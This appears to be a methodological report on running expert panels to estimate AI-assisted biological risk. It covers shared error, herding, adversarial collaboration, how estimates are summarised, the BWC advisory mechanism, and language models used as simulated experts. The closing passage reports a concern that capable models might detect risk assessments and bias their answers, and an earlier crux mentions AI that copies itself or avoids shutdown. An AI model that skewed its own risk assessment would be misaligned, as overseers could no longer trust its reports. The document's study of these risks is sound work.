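| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent experts. Doubling the panel barely helps, while reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the effective number of independent experts by half. Organisers with money for more experts should therefore look for people who learned about the subject differently, such as someone who trains vaccine technicians, before they add a third specialist who has read the same papers.

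The 0.5 is only an illustration. Organisers can estimate the real figure by checking whether members err in the same direction on the calibration questions, though 15 questions give only a rough estimate. The figure may differ between target questions, and it is probably higher where members have only one good study to read.

Shared error also makes a narrow range of answers misleading. Suppose 12 experts estimate a completion rate, each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5. Half of the variance is then common to everyone and can't show up as disagreement, so the experts' answers have a standard deviation of only about 7 points. An analyst who treated the answers as independent would divide 7 by the square root of 12 to get a standard error of about 2 points, and would report a 95% margin of error of about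 4 points for the panel's average, when the correct margin is about 14 points.

If the correlation were 0.8, the experts would agree more closely, but their average would be less reliable. The analyst would report a margin of about 2.5 points, while the correct margin would be almost 18. A linear pool avoids the analyst's mistake because its range doesn't shrink just from more people giving similar answers. But that range covers the shared error only if the experts have made their own ranges wide enough to allow for it.

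### Learning or herding

The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk converged in the second survey, and Parry and colleagues suggested that the additional information had helped to build consensus. But the forecasters had received the Active Site result and one another's answers together, so the estimates could have converged through learning or through *herding* (moving towards other people's answers without new evidence). The loss of the 12 people who didn't return could also explain part of the convergence, if some of them had given extreme estimates.

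Even if it was all learning, the 65 people who returned had learned from the same trial, in which only four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks. By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%. If one forecaster drew the wrong conclusion from so few successes, most of the others probably did too. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 65 forecasters would count for about two independent judgments.

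Their forecasts for a 2026 repeat show how misleading a narrow range can be. The middle half of the forecasters expected between 6% and 7.5% of the AI group to succeed. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes falls in that range, and even if the true success rate were 7%, the chance of that result would be about 18%. The forecasters may well have understood this, since the range shows the spread of their best estimates, not how uncertain each person was. But a government that saw only "6% to 7.5%" could easily mistake agreement about the best guess for confidence in the outcome.

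To separate learning from herding, the organisers need to release the evidence and the group's answers at different times:

1. Members give a private estimate.
2. The organisers send everyone the new evidence, without anybody's estimates, and members estimate again.
3. The organisers reveal the group's answers and reasons, and members estimate a third time.

Suppose the middle half of a panel's estimates runs from 10% to 40% at first, from 5% to 20% after members read the evidence, and from 9% to 11% after they see each other's answers. The first change is a response to the evidence. The second looks like herding, unless members can name a fact or an argument that changed their minds. The organisers should ask them for one. Moving towards other people's answers can be sensible when those people know something different, but if they have all read the same trial, a member who treats their agreement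 as extra support is counting the trial twice.

Like the reef study, Hanea and colleagues' study of geopolitical forecasts had no control group. Participants who posted more comments and shared more sources were more accurate, but their ranges were not reliably narrower. Hanea and colleagues speculate that ranges narrowed after discussion because people had seen each other's ranges, not because of the arguments. The link between participation and accuracy is weak evidence that discussion helps, since keen participants may simply be better forecasters.

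The three-step procedure requires an extra round of estimates from members, and some will drop out. It also delays the discussion in which members catch misreadings. The organisers can catch some of these earlier by answering questions about wording at any stage, as long as nobody mentions a number.

### Arguing against the shared view

Private estimates won't expose an assumption that all the members share. Someone has to argue against it, and the easiest way to arrange this is to appoint a *devil's advocate*, a member whose job is to attack the majority view. On the biological panel, this person might argue that the Active Site result is very weak evidence about models released a year later.

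Another option is to set up rival teams that each make the best case for a different answer. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking in groups that analysed a business problem. Groups using either method made better recommendations than the consensus groups, and rival teams were the best at exposing hidden assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to work together again, which matters for a panel that has to meet every year.

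A devil's advocate is also a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people thought of more and better ideas when a group member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The role-playing could even prompt members to think of more support for what they already believed. If the panel includes a sincere dissenter, the organisers should ask that person to make the case. They need a devil's advocate only when everyone agrees, and rotating the role helps prevent the panel from routinely ignoring one member.

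### Opponents who look for the deciding fact

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. They first have to describe each other's position fairly and then agree on a test. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a large example, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, on the risk that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about the risk.

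For eight weeks in 2023, the participants debated on an online forum and held video calls every two weeks in pairs, with one person from each side. Moderators ran most of the calls. On each call, the pair summarised each other's views and then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the long-run risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for deeper work.

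| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The two sides hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave a reason unrelated to the project, which was how governments and the public had responded to AI. In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. The result is somewhat reassuring about herding, since two months of discussion did not push the groups into agreement. But Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen the participants for their strong disagreement, so an ordinary panel might yield to group pressure more easily.

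One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The effect is small partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also expect a more than 10% chance of raising that estimate above 1%, since that possibility alone would put the present estimate above 0.1%. The two sides also cared about different evidence. Sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or new lethal technologies, while the concerned group's top cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems safe.

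Another informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this crux was informative mainly because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new information, but they couldn't rule out that members would simply be deferring to their peers.

Researchers who have tried adversarial collaboration elsewhere are fairly positive about it. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Most found them harder than ordinary research, mainly because of long negotiations over methods, but serious conflicts were rare. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. These figures are probably too favourable, because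 all the respondents came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had abandoned one replied.

The dispute over tacit knowledge suits this method better than extinction does, because laboratory trials can produce an answer within a year or two. The organisers could pair a member who thinks written guidance is enough for most beginners with one who thinks most will fail for lack of hands-on skill. Before Active Site reports the results of its second trial, both would write down what they would conclude if 5%, 20% or 40% of the AI group succeeded. If their conclusions differ even at 40%, the trial won't settle their disagreement, and they should look for what else divides them. For example, one may doubt that success with a harmless stand-in predicts success elsewhere. No forthcoming result is likely to settle how many people would attempt an attack, so the panel should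 expect two well-explained positions on that question instead of agreement.

The method also takes by far the most time of these safeguards. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, which suggests something like 1,200 hours for all 22 people. Staff also moderated about 35 calls of an hour each. A panel that meets for two days could have one pair work on one question between meetings. It should choose a question whose answer would change the government's decision and on which new evidence is expected.

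## From combined estimates to a finding the panel can issue

After the last round, the organisers have a list of estimates, but the government wants a few sentences it can act on. When risks are this small, how the organisers summarise the list can change the message as much as anything the experts said in discussion.

### Three summaries of the same list

Suppose five experts put the annual risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The table gives three common summaries of their answers and shows how a more extreme expert would affect each one.

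| Summary | Result | One in how many years | If the 5% were 50% | If the 0.01% were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 333 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 1.28% | 78 | 10.3% | 1.28% |
| Geometric mean | 0.27% | 367 | 0.43% | 0.11% |

The median is the middle expert's answer. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so it describes typical opinion well but is a poor guide to expected harm.

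The mean is the probability of the event if each of the five experts is equally likely to be right. A government deciding what to spend on vaccines needs this number, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 5% is worth insuring against. For a question about a single event, the equal-weight linear pool also gives the mean, so a panel that has adopted the pool has already chosen it. The mean's weakness is that one expert here accounts for 1 of its 1.28 percentage points.

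The organisers calculate the geometric mean by multiplying the five estimates and taking the fifth root. It gives the typical order of magnitude, and treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors. Very low estimates lower it sharply, and a single zero makes it zero. Some forecasters use the geometric mean of the odds instead, but for small risks the two are nearly the same (0.28% here).

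Over ten years, the middle expert's figure implies about a 3% chance of at least one epidemic, while the average of the five experts' ten-year chances is almost 11%. (Averaging first and then converting would give about 12%.)

Suppose the government has said it will require stricter safeguards if the risk exceeds 1% a year. The mean is above 1% and the other two summaries are well below it. Anyone who sees the five numbers before choosing a summary can pick the one that supports the policy they already wanted, and nobody could prove bad faith, because there is a reasonable case for each. The organisers should therefore choose the summary, the rounding and the treatment of zeros when they write the questions.

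For a panel advising on expensive precautions, the mean is a sensible headline figure if the median and the full list of estimates appear beside it. The organisers can also recalculate the mean leaving out each expert in turn. Here it would range from 0.35% without the highest estimate to 1.6% without the lowest. Because the mean depends so heavily on the highest estimate, readers should look closely at that expert's reasons.

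### When the panel splits in two

No single summary works well if the panel divides into camps. Suppose six of the 12 members say 0.02%, 0.03%, 0.05%, 0.05%, 0.08% and 0.1%, and the other six say 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The median is 0.55%, which matches no member's view. If the member at 0.1% moved to 1%, the median would rise to 1%, and if the member at 1% moved to 0.1%, it would fall to 0.1%. The mean, about 1.2%, is steadier, but it hides that half the panel puts the risk at less than a tenth of that.

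The organisers should first find out whether the split is real. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, say that "two schools of thought" whose ranges don't overlap may mean that the question is ambiguous or that the experts know different things, and that this is a reason to go back to them. If the split remains, the panel should publish a separate distribution for each camp and say how many members are in it. Twelve estimates will often show a gap by chance, so the organisers need to define a split before they see any answers, for example as two groups of at least three whose 90% ranges don't overlap.

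The organisers can then trace the disagreement to particular questions by comparing the estimates of a typical member of each camp at each stage of an attack. They can do this because the panel has estimated each stage separately. These figures are also invented.

| Stage | Lower camp | Higher camp | Ratio | Lower camp's risk with only this figure changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.20% |
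| Success in the laboratory | 2% | 10% | 5 | 0.25% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.08% |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.06% |
| Annual risk | 0.05% | 2% | 40 | |

The camps are 40-fold apart on the annual risk but nearly agree about epidemics. Swapping their figures for laboratory success changes the result most, followed closely by swapping their figures for the number of attempts. This is useful to a government because it can pay for a laboratory trial, but no experiment will show how many people would try. The effect of a swap is this clear only when the risk is calculated by simply multiplying the stages together. If a member's figure for one stage depends on another, the organisers should swap in both directions and report both results.

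### The ice-sheet dispute

An argument about sea level shows how much can depend on the way experts' estimates are summarised. In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published an elicitation in which glaciologists estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level under several amounts of warming. Bamber and Aspinall combined the answers using Cooke's performance weights. The combined median for 2100 was 29 centimetres, and the 95th percentile was 84 centimetres.

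Two years later Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal reanalysed the same answers. They thought the analysis should reflect how much the experts disagreed, so they built what they called a consensus distribution. Its 95th percentile was 53 centimetres, 31 centimetres lower than in the earlier analysis, although no expert had changed an estimate. People who plan sea defences care most about this upper end.

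Bamber and colleagues replied that the critics had misread the weighting. The original questionnaire asked experts to rate their own expertise, but the analysis never used those ratings. Bamber and colleagues also argued that the critics' consensus distribution was an elaborate way of averaging percentiles. The critics had fitted separate curves through the experts' low estimates, medians and high estimates. If the critics used least squares, the usual method, each fit gives a plain average, because the average of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance from them.

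Bamber and colleagues then showed what averaging percentiles does to two experts' probability densities, f and g. The averaged forecast has the density

2 ÷ (1/f + 1/g),

which is the harmonic mean of the two. Harmonic means stay close to the smaller number, so 0.01 and 0.99 give 0.0198. They conclude that a value tends to get little probability if even one expert thinks it unlikely. That is too simple, because the formula compares the two densities at the same percentile, not at the same sea level. In the earlier example of experts with ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, averaging favoured values in between that both experts thought unlikely.

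Bamber and colleagues' better argument is that averaged percentiles have a poor track record, failing even at the 0.1% level in nine of 33 past studies. An averaged range is only as wide as the average expert's, however far apart the experts are, so de Vries and van de Wal's method hides the disagreement they rightly wanted readers to see. Bamber and colleagues also say that their experts had not formed two separate schools, and they accept that other researchers might reasonably fit different curves to the answers.

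Bamber's team ran a larger elicitation in 2018. It gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 51 centimetres by 2100 in a world 5°C warmer, with a 95th percentile of 178 centimetres. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used these results in its 2021 report, but only in projections that it labelled low confidence and kept apart from its main ranges. A panel on AI and biology could ask for its results to be presented the same way, so that planners see the high figure without mistaking it for the output of a tested model.

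### A specimen finding

For the split panel of 12, the published finding might read as follows.

> The panel estimated the chance that a deliberate release by a small group during 2028 will start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, assuming that AI models and their safeguards stay as they were in October 2026. The 12 members' estimates range from 0.02% (one in 5,000) to 4% (one in 25), with six members at about 0.05% and six at about 2%. Before anyone answered, the panel decided to report the average, which is about 1% but does not describe the view of most members. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from two judgments. The higher group expects one in ten of the beginners who try the laboratory work with AI to succeed, and about two serious attempts a year. The lower group expects one in 50 to succeed, and one serious attempt every two years. A new laboratory trial could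 narrow the disagreement about beginners' success, but the panel knows of no evidence that is likely to settle the number of attempts by 2028. One member of the higher group objects that estimates built around beginners leave out trained biologists with AI, who she thinks are the greater danger. An annex gives her reasons and all 12 estimates.

Newspapers will probably quote one line, so the average comes right after the sentence about the two groups. The assumption about safeguards also comes early in the finding, because a reader who imagines a model with no filters would expect a different number.

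### Agreeing on the method and not on the answer

In the ice-sheet dispute, the argument about method began after everyone knew the result. Under Cooke's idea of *rational consensus*, parties who disagree about the answer agree on a procedure before anyone knows what it will produce. They then accept the result as the group's probability for the decision at hand without having to believe it privately, much as two companies in arbitration accept the ruling.

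A party can still withdraw afterwards, but it has to show that the procedure broke a condition that everyone had accepted. Disliking the number isn't enough. Cooke sets four conditions:

- outsiders can check the data and reproduce the result;
- the organisers test the experts' probabilities against known facts;
- the scoring rewards experts for saying what they believe;
- nobody ranks the experts before the results are in.

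Parties can often guess whether a method will raise or lower the estimate. With small risks and wide disagreement, the mean will nearly always be higher than the median, so a government that wants a low figure will argue for the median. Calibration questions about AI test scores favour people who expect rapid change. The parties will therefore bargain over the method partly with the result in mind. This is still better than arguing about the result itself, because they have to give reasons that would apply whatever the numbers turned out to be.

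### The World Health Organization's food estimates

The World Health Organization (WHO) has already published global figures that rest partly on elicitation. In 2007 it set up a group to estimate how much illness food causes. The group concluded that 31 foodborne diseases caused more than 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths in 2010. Many of these diseases also spread through water, soil, animals or other people, and most countries had no data on what share of cases came from food.

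The group used experts only where data were lacking, leaving out hazards that come entirely from food and several chemicals with adequate exposure data. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016) describe the panels for the remaining 19 hazards in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*. There were 19 panels of six to 15 people, drawn from 72 experts and covering 14 regions of the world. Experts nominated other experts, and the organisers screened them for experience and declared interests. They did not select on publications alone, because that would have excluded field workers and food-safety staff in poorer countries. The experts were unpaid, and the people who chose them could not serve on the panels. Facilitators asked the calibration questions by telephone without showing them in advance.

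In a companion study, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017) asked 73 experts which foods carry 11 of the hazards. The experts had four weeks to complete their tables and could consult any source. Their answers depend on a definition that is easy to miss. If a cook cuts raw chicken and then a salad with the same knife, and the salad makes someone ill, this study attributes the illness to the chicken. Hald and colleagues instead counted the route by which a hazard directly reached the person.

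Hoffmann and colleagues found wide uncertainty, but their regional results broadly agreed with earlier research from Europe and North America. This is only mildly reassuring, because the experts may have read that research. They calculated results with both equal and performance weights, and reported the performance-weighted ones because these were more informative and no less accurate. Because that reason depends on the results, a sceptic could ask what they would have reported if the comparison had gone the other way. They could have answered this in advance by writing down a rule for choosing between the weights.

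WHO's group used the experts' answers in its official totals, although only four of the 72 experts had passed the usual calibration threshold. Hald and colleagues call their estimates the best current guidance for decision-makers, which is a modest claim because nobody had produced competing worldwide figures. An estimate of AI-enabled biological risk would face more hostility, because companies and governments already hold positions on it, and some would lose money or influence if the figure were unfavorable to them.

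### A treaty body that works by consensus

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no formal system for checking compliance and no standing scientific panel. In 2022 its member states decided to develop a scientific advisory mechanism, and a Working Group has been negotiating the details ever since.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, proposes a Review Group to which every member state could send one expert. Up to 25 of these experts would form a Reporting Committee, and temporary groups could take on narrow technical questions. The experts would serve as individuals and could advise but not decide policy. The Review Group would adopt an annual review by consensus, "including different and any minority views".

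The mechanism does not exist yet. The Working Group ended its December 2025 session without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded, and met twice more in 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegations agreed in August that the Review Group would report to member states every year and that the five-yearly Review Conference would receive a compilation. But the chair set aside the role of consensus in the new bodies because views were too far apart. A United Nations transcript from the negotiations shows that he got one paragraph accepted except for the words "by consensus", which were left open.

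CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that 93.5% of the text had formal or informal agreement when the August session closed. All of it is provisional, so any state can go back on its position if the whole document fails. The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questions whether the progress so far is enough to finish on time. Even if the session succeeds, the Review Conference in 2027 has to approve the mechanism.

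Some of this suits rational consensus well, because a text that records minority views can easily include 12 separate estimates. Delegations were already stressing the importance of minority opinions two years earlier, according to CBW Events (2024). In February 2026 they talked about "factual" and "substantive" reports. CBW Events (2026) inferred from their usage that factual reports summarise differing views, while substantive ones contain conclusions and recommendations. A table of individual estimates with reasons would count as factual in that sense, so it might be accepted where a recommendation would not.

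Performance weights would be much harder to accept. If 27% of members score above the usual threshold, as in past studies, only about seven people on a 25-person committee would receive any weight. The other 18 would have to tell the governments that nominated them that their answers were not used. Equal weights avoid this, and the organisers could still meet Cooke's testing condition by scoring the combined forecast and publishing the result.

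The larger doubt is whether these governments can commit to a method and stick to it. In August, several delegations refused in the formal meeting to accept wording they had agreed to in informal talks. The December 2025 meeting could not agree on its own programme of work or rules of procedure (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). If every report needs consensus, one government can wait to see the combined estimate and then block the report.

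One workable design is for governments to agree to the procedure once and never vote on the result. They could set up a temporary group of about 12 experts, whose terms of reference would specify the questions, give each expert's estimates equal weight and say how to summarize them. A group that size could also discuss the questions more easily than the Review Group, which could have well over 100 members. The experts' estimates would be published automatically as their own, and the Review Group would then adopt a consensus text that notes the estimates and records objections. The experts would also have to declare conflicts of interest, though delegations have not settled what happens to someone who doesn't. If governments can't agree to this design, an academy of sciences could run the elicitation independently, and any willing government could submit the results as a working paper.

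### Whether numbers claim too much

Diplomats may resist for a better reason: a figure such as 1.28% makes a guess look like a measurement. People will quote it without the range, and officials can cite it instead of justifying their decisions. Specialists share this worry, and Murray and colleagues warned readers not to base decisions on the exact figures they reported.

The usual reply is that a verbal finding rests on the same guesses but makes them harder to see. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all approved the sentence, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A statement that AI "may meaningfully increase" biological risk would likewise hide the panel's 40-fold disagreement.

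The reply is right about words, but it doesn't make the numbers any more accurate. Numbers do let people find out when a forecast is wrong. The Active Site trial showed that the forecasts for AI users were far too high. If the forecasters had written only that AI would "probably help", people could still be arguing about whether they were wrong.

That advantage is weakest for estimates of the annual risk of an epidemic. Nobody will be able to check these for decades, so a precise-looking figure can do the most harm there. The panel should round such estimates to one significant figure, give the range before the average, and print the calibration results on the same page, even if they are embarrassing. If the combined forecast does badly on the calibration questions, the panel should publish only the members' separate estimates and their reasons.

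## Repeating the exercise as AI systems change

The specimen finding assumes that AI models and their safeguards stay as they were in October 2026. Models change so quickly that this assumption could be out of date before the panel publishes, so the organisers need to plan the next round while writing the questions for the first.

### Five months from question to report

A careful elicitation with a panel of 12 might run like this.

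| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Write the target questions, the selection criteria and the rules for combining answers |
| 3–9 | Recruit experts, check their interests, write and pilot the calibration questions |
| 10 | Train the members and ask the calibration questions |
| 11–13 | Collect first private estimates |
| 14 | Hold the discussion |
| 15–16 | Collect second estimates |
| 17–22 | Analyse the answers, check the text for security, publish |

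Recruitment is hard to speed up. SaferAI approached 43 specialists to recruit nine for its cyber study. At that rate, filling a 15-person panel would take about 70 invitations. Estimating is also slow. Murray and colleagues needed up to 50 estimates from each expert in each round, because they asked about ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. They report in their methodology paper that one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

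Four leading models came out in the six months that Active Site took to publish its trial. At that rate, about three would come out during a five-month elicitation. Test scores also change quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% to 60%.

### Answers that outlast a model

Readers will go on quoting an estimate about "current AI" for years, with no clear way to tell when it is out of date. Naming the models fixes that, but the estimate then doesn't cover their successors. An estimate tied to a capability level stays useful for longer. Murray and colleagues plotted a line through each expert's answers for tasks of rising difficulty, so that they could read off values for later models.

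A biological panel could do the same with its ranked laboratory-planning problems. Suppose it forecasts the completion rate in a repeated trial for AI that reliably solves problems up to each of levels 1 to 5, and its median forecasts are 7%, 10%, 18%, 30% and 45%. When a new model reaches level 3, the organisers can look up the panel's forecast of 18% the same day.

This fails if a model solves level 4 but not level 3, since AI systems don't always pass tasks in the order that humans find difficult. It also fails once a model passes level 5, so the top level should be well beyond the ability of any model on sale. Experts may also change their minds about a conditional answer once its condition is met, as seems to have happened with the virology test. A stored answer is therefore provisional until a few members have confirmed it.

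The panel should answer a separate question about safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use everything a model can do, and suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets such access. For biological weapons, this probability should multiply only the part of the risk that AI adds, because attackers without AI can still use the internet. Suppose the annual risk is 0.1% without AI and 0.5% with an unrestricted model. If 90% of attackers could get unrestricted access, the risk is 0.1% + 0.9 × 0.4%, or 0.46%. If better filters cut access to 30%, the panel needs to revise only that number, and the risk falls to 0.22%.

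### What should start a new round

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how often to update risk estimates. They didn't agree on a frequency, but most thought that important new evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule alone would be too slow in some periods and wasteful in others. The table turns their idea into four triggers for a biological panel and tests each against events so far.

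| Trigger | Test on past evidence | What to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| A trial result falls outside the panel's 90% range | Active Site's AI group managed 5.2%, against a median forecast of 27% | Success in the laboratory and at the next stage |
| A model reaches a new level on the panel's scale | OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists in 2025, but the later median risk was still 0.3% | The stored answer for that level |
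| Safeguards change, for instance when a downloadable model reaches a level that only filtered models had reached | In a hypothetical case, safeguards cut experts' median risk from 1.25% to 0.4% | Attackers' access to an unrestricted model |
| Investigators confirm that AI helped in an attack or attempt | The trials and surveys offer no biological case to test it on | Number of attempts and the stage where AI helped |

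The trial trigger does best. Active Site's result was a surprise, and 35 of the 65 forecasters who answered again changed their estimates. The benchmark trigger is more likely to waste people's time, and it would be unworkable if every leading model set it off, because the panel would have to start again every six or seven weeks. The safeguards trigger may matter most, judging by the size of the change, but the evidence for it comes from imagined scenarios.

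A misuse trigger should depend on the details of a case rather than the number of cases, because at the historical rate, about one year in six would have two or more attacks by chance alone. It can also be hard to learn what AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues note that even in cybersecurity, the usual public records of software flaws don't include whether AI played a part.

Before starting a round, the organisers can send the news to every member and ask privately whether it would change any of their estimates by a factor of two or more. If three of the 12 say yes, the panel answers the affected questions again. A yearly round is still worth keeping, because ten small improvements might add up to a large one without any one of them prompting a new round.

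Workshop participants also wanted a record of the assumptions behind each estimate. One entry might read, "Laboratory success: 2%. Assumes that models still recommend wrong materials for DNA work. Source: Active Site's records." If a new model recommends the right materials, the organisers know which estimate to revisit. Somebody has to maintain the record, though, and participants feared that risk modelling and AI evaluation have too little money and staff to keep up.

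### Repeating part of the questionnaire

A partial round might take three weeks, but the panel should also reconsider the stage after the one that changed, because a change in one stage can affect the next. The lower camp in the split panel put success in the laboratory at 2% and the annual risk at 0.05%. If a new trial persuades this camp to raise laboratory success to 6%, the risk appears to triple to 0.15%. But if the extra people who succeed there are less capable, and success outside the laboratory falls from 25% to 15%, the risk is only 0.09%.

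It helps to repeat one question that the news shouldn't affect, such as how likely a release is to become an epidemic. If that estimate rises too, members may be reacting to alarming headlines. Members should also answer before seeing their old estimates, so that they don't copy them.

Changes in membership can look like changes in risk. The split panel's average was about 1.15%. If the member who said 4% leaves and the replacement says 0.1%, the average drops to 0.83%, although nobody has changed their mind. The 11 members who stayed averaged 0.89% both times. The organisers should therefore publish both the full panel's new estimate and the change among members who answered in both rounds. They should also replace departing members with people from the same field, and never replace more than three at once. New members can answer the whole questionnaire when they join, which gives the organisers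 a baseline for the next round.

### Panels made of language models

A *simulated expert* is a language model told to answer as a particular kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels of five simulated experts, all using the same model. Each expert gives an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model writes an anonymous summary, and the experts estimate again. GPT-5.1 reran SaferAI's nine-expert ransomware study in about 11 minutes for $11.

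Nobody knows the true values in that study, so Lorenz and Fritz first tried an easier task with known answers. They took three sets of hacking problems, hid the score of one AI system at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for simply guessing the mean of the other systems' scores. When they removed the names of the systems and the tests, the estimates became much worse, which suggests that the panels had been using that information.

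This is good evidence that language models can estimate a missing result that falls between known ones. It is weaker evidence that they can predict the results of new models, which often outperform all earlier ones. On the largest set of problems, the panels' biggest errors came when the hidden system beat every system they had been shown. The panels' ranges also contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

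The comparisons with people are harder to interpret because GPT-5.1's agreement with experts depends on which experts it is compared with. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of specialists estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with increasingly capable AI. GPT-5.1's answers differed from one group's by an average of 5 points. But the two groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6 points.

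In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates were mostly close to the humans' for probabilities but not for quantities. These are the median answers for the most capable AI.

| | Without AI | Nine human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives 12,000 attempts a year for the humans and about 157,000 for the Opus panel, 13 times as many.

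SaferAI had already run its own simulated panel on the same scenario, with five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a single round. Murray and colleagues found that its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the humans ended up expecting a far larger increase in total risk from AI, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and sometimes implausibly gave a lower risk for a more capable AI.

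For the same attack, one Anthropic model gave quantities well below the humans' and another gave quantities well above them, so an organiser couldn't correct the simulated answers by multiplying them all by the same factor. The comparison also doesn't show whether the humans or the models were right, because nobody knows how many criminals would join in if AI improved. Even where people and models agree, they might have learned the same mistake from the same articles. Neither project tested biological questions, and the two aren't fully independent, since Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report.

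Simulated panels may be more useful for finding badly written questions. According to the ransomware worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. When asked for the average ransom, the humans started from $550,000, but four of the five personas in each panel started from about $165,000, which is 30% of that figure. After Lorenz and Fritz made the wording clearer, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. Simulated experts can apparently herd too, since the one persona in the original Opus panel that had read the question as intended cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 in the second round because that answer was an outlier.

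Rerunning a panel with new evidence is just as easy. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation with GPT-5.1 and added later observations, the median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. They don't claim that the size of this drop is correct.

### Objections to simulated experts

Answers from five personas do not carry the weight of answers from five independent experts. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave first answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After one round of feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) repeats earlier researchers' warnings that synthetic answers can exaggerate agreement. Using models from several companies helps,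 but they have probably learned from much of the same public text, so their errors will still be correlated.

A model may also have seen the answers to calibration questions during training. Lorenz and Fritz checked this by asking the models to recall Cybench scores without any other information. The errors were 13 to 19 points, compared with under 5 when the models could see the other systems' results, so memory alone doesn't explain the models' accuracy. A biological panel would need its own check, because Active Site's results have been public since February 2026 and newer models may well know them. Questions about results that don't exist yet avoid the problem.

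The hardest objection to answer is that the models would be judging the dangers of systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, call this circular and warn that more capable models might detect when they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers. Although human experts have interests too, and organisers can compare models from rival developers, the panel of 12 excludes employees of AI companies because of their interests, and it would be odd to then let a company's model help judge the risks of that company's next product.

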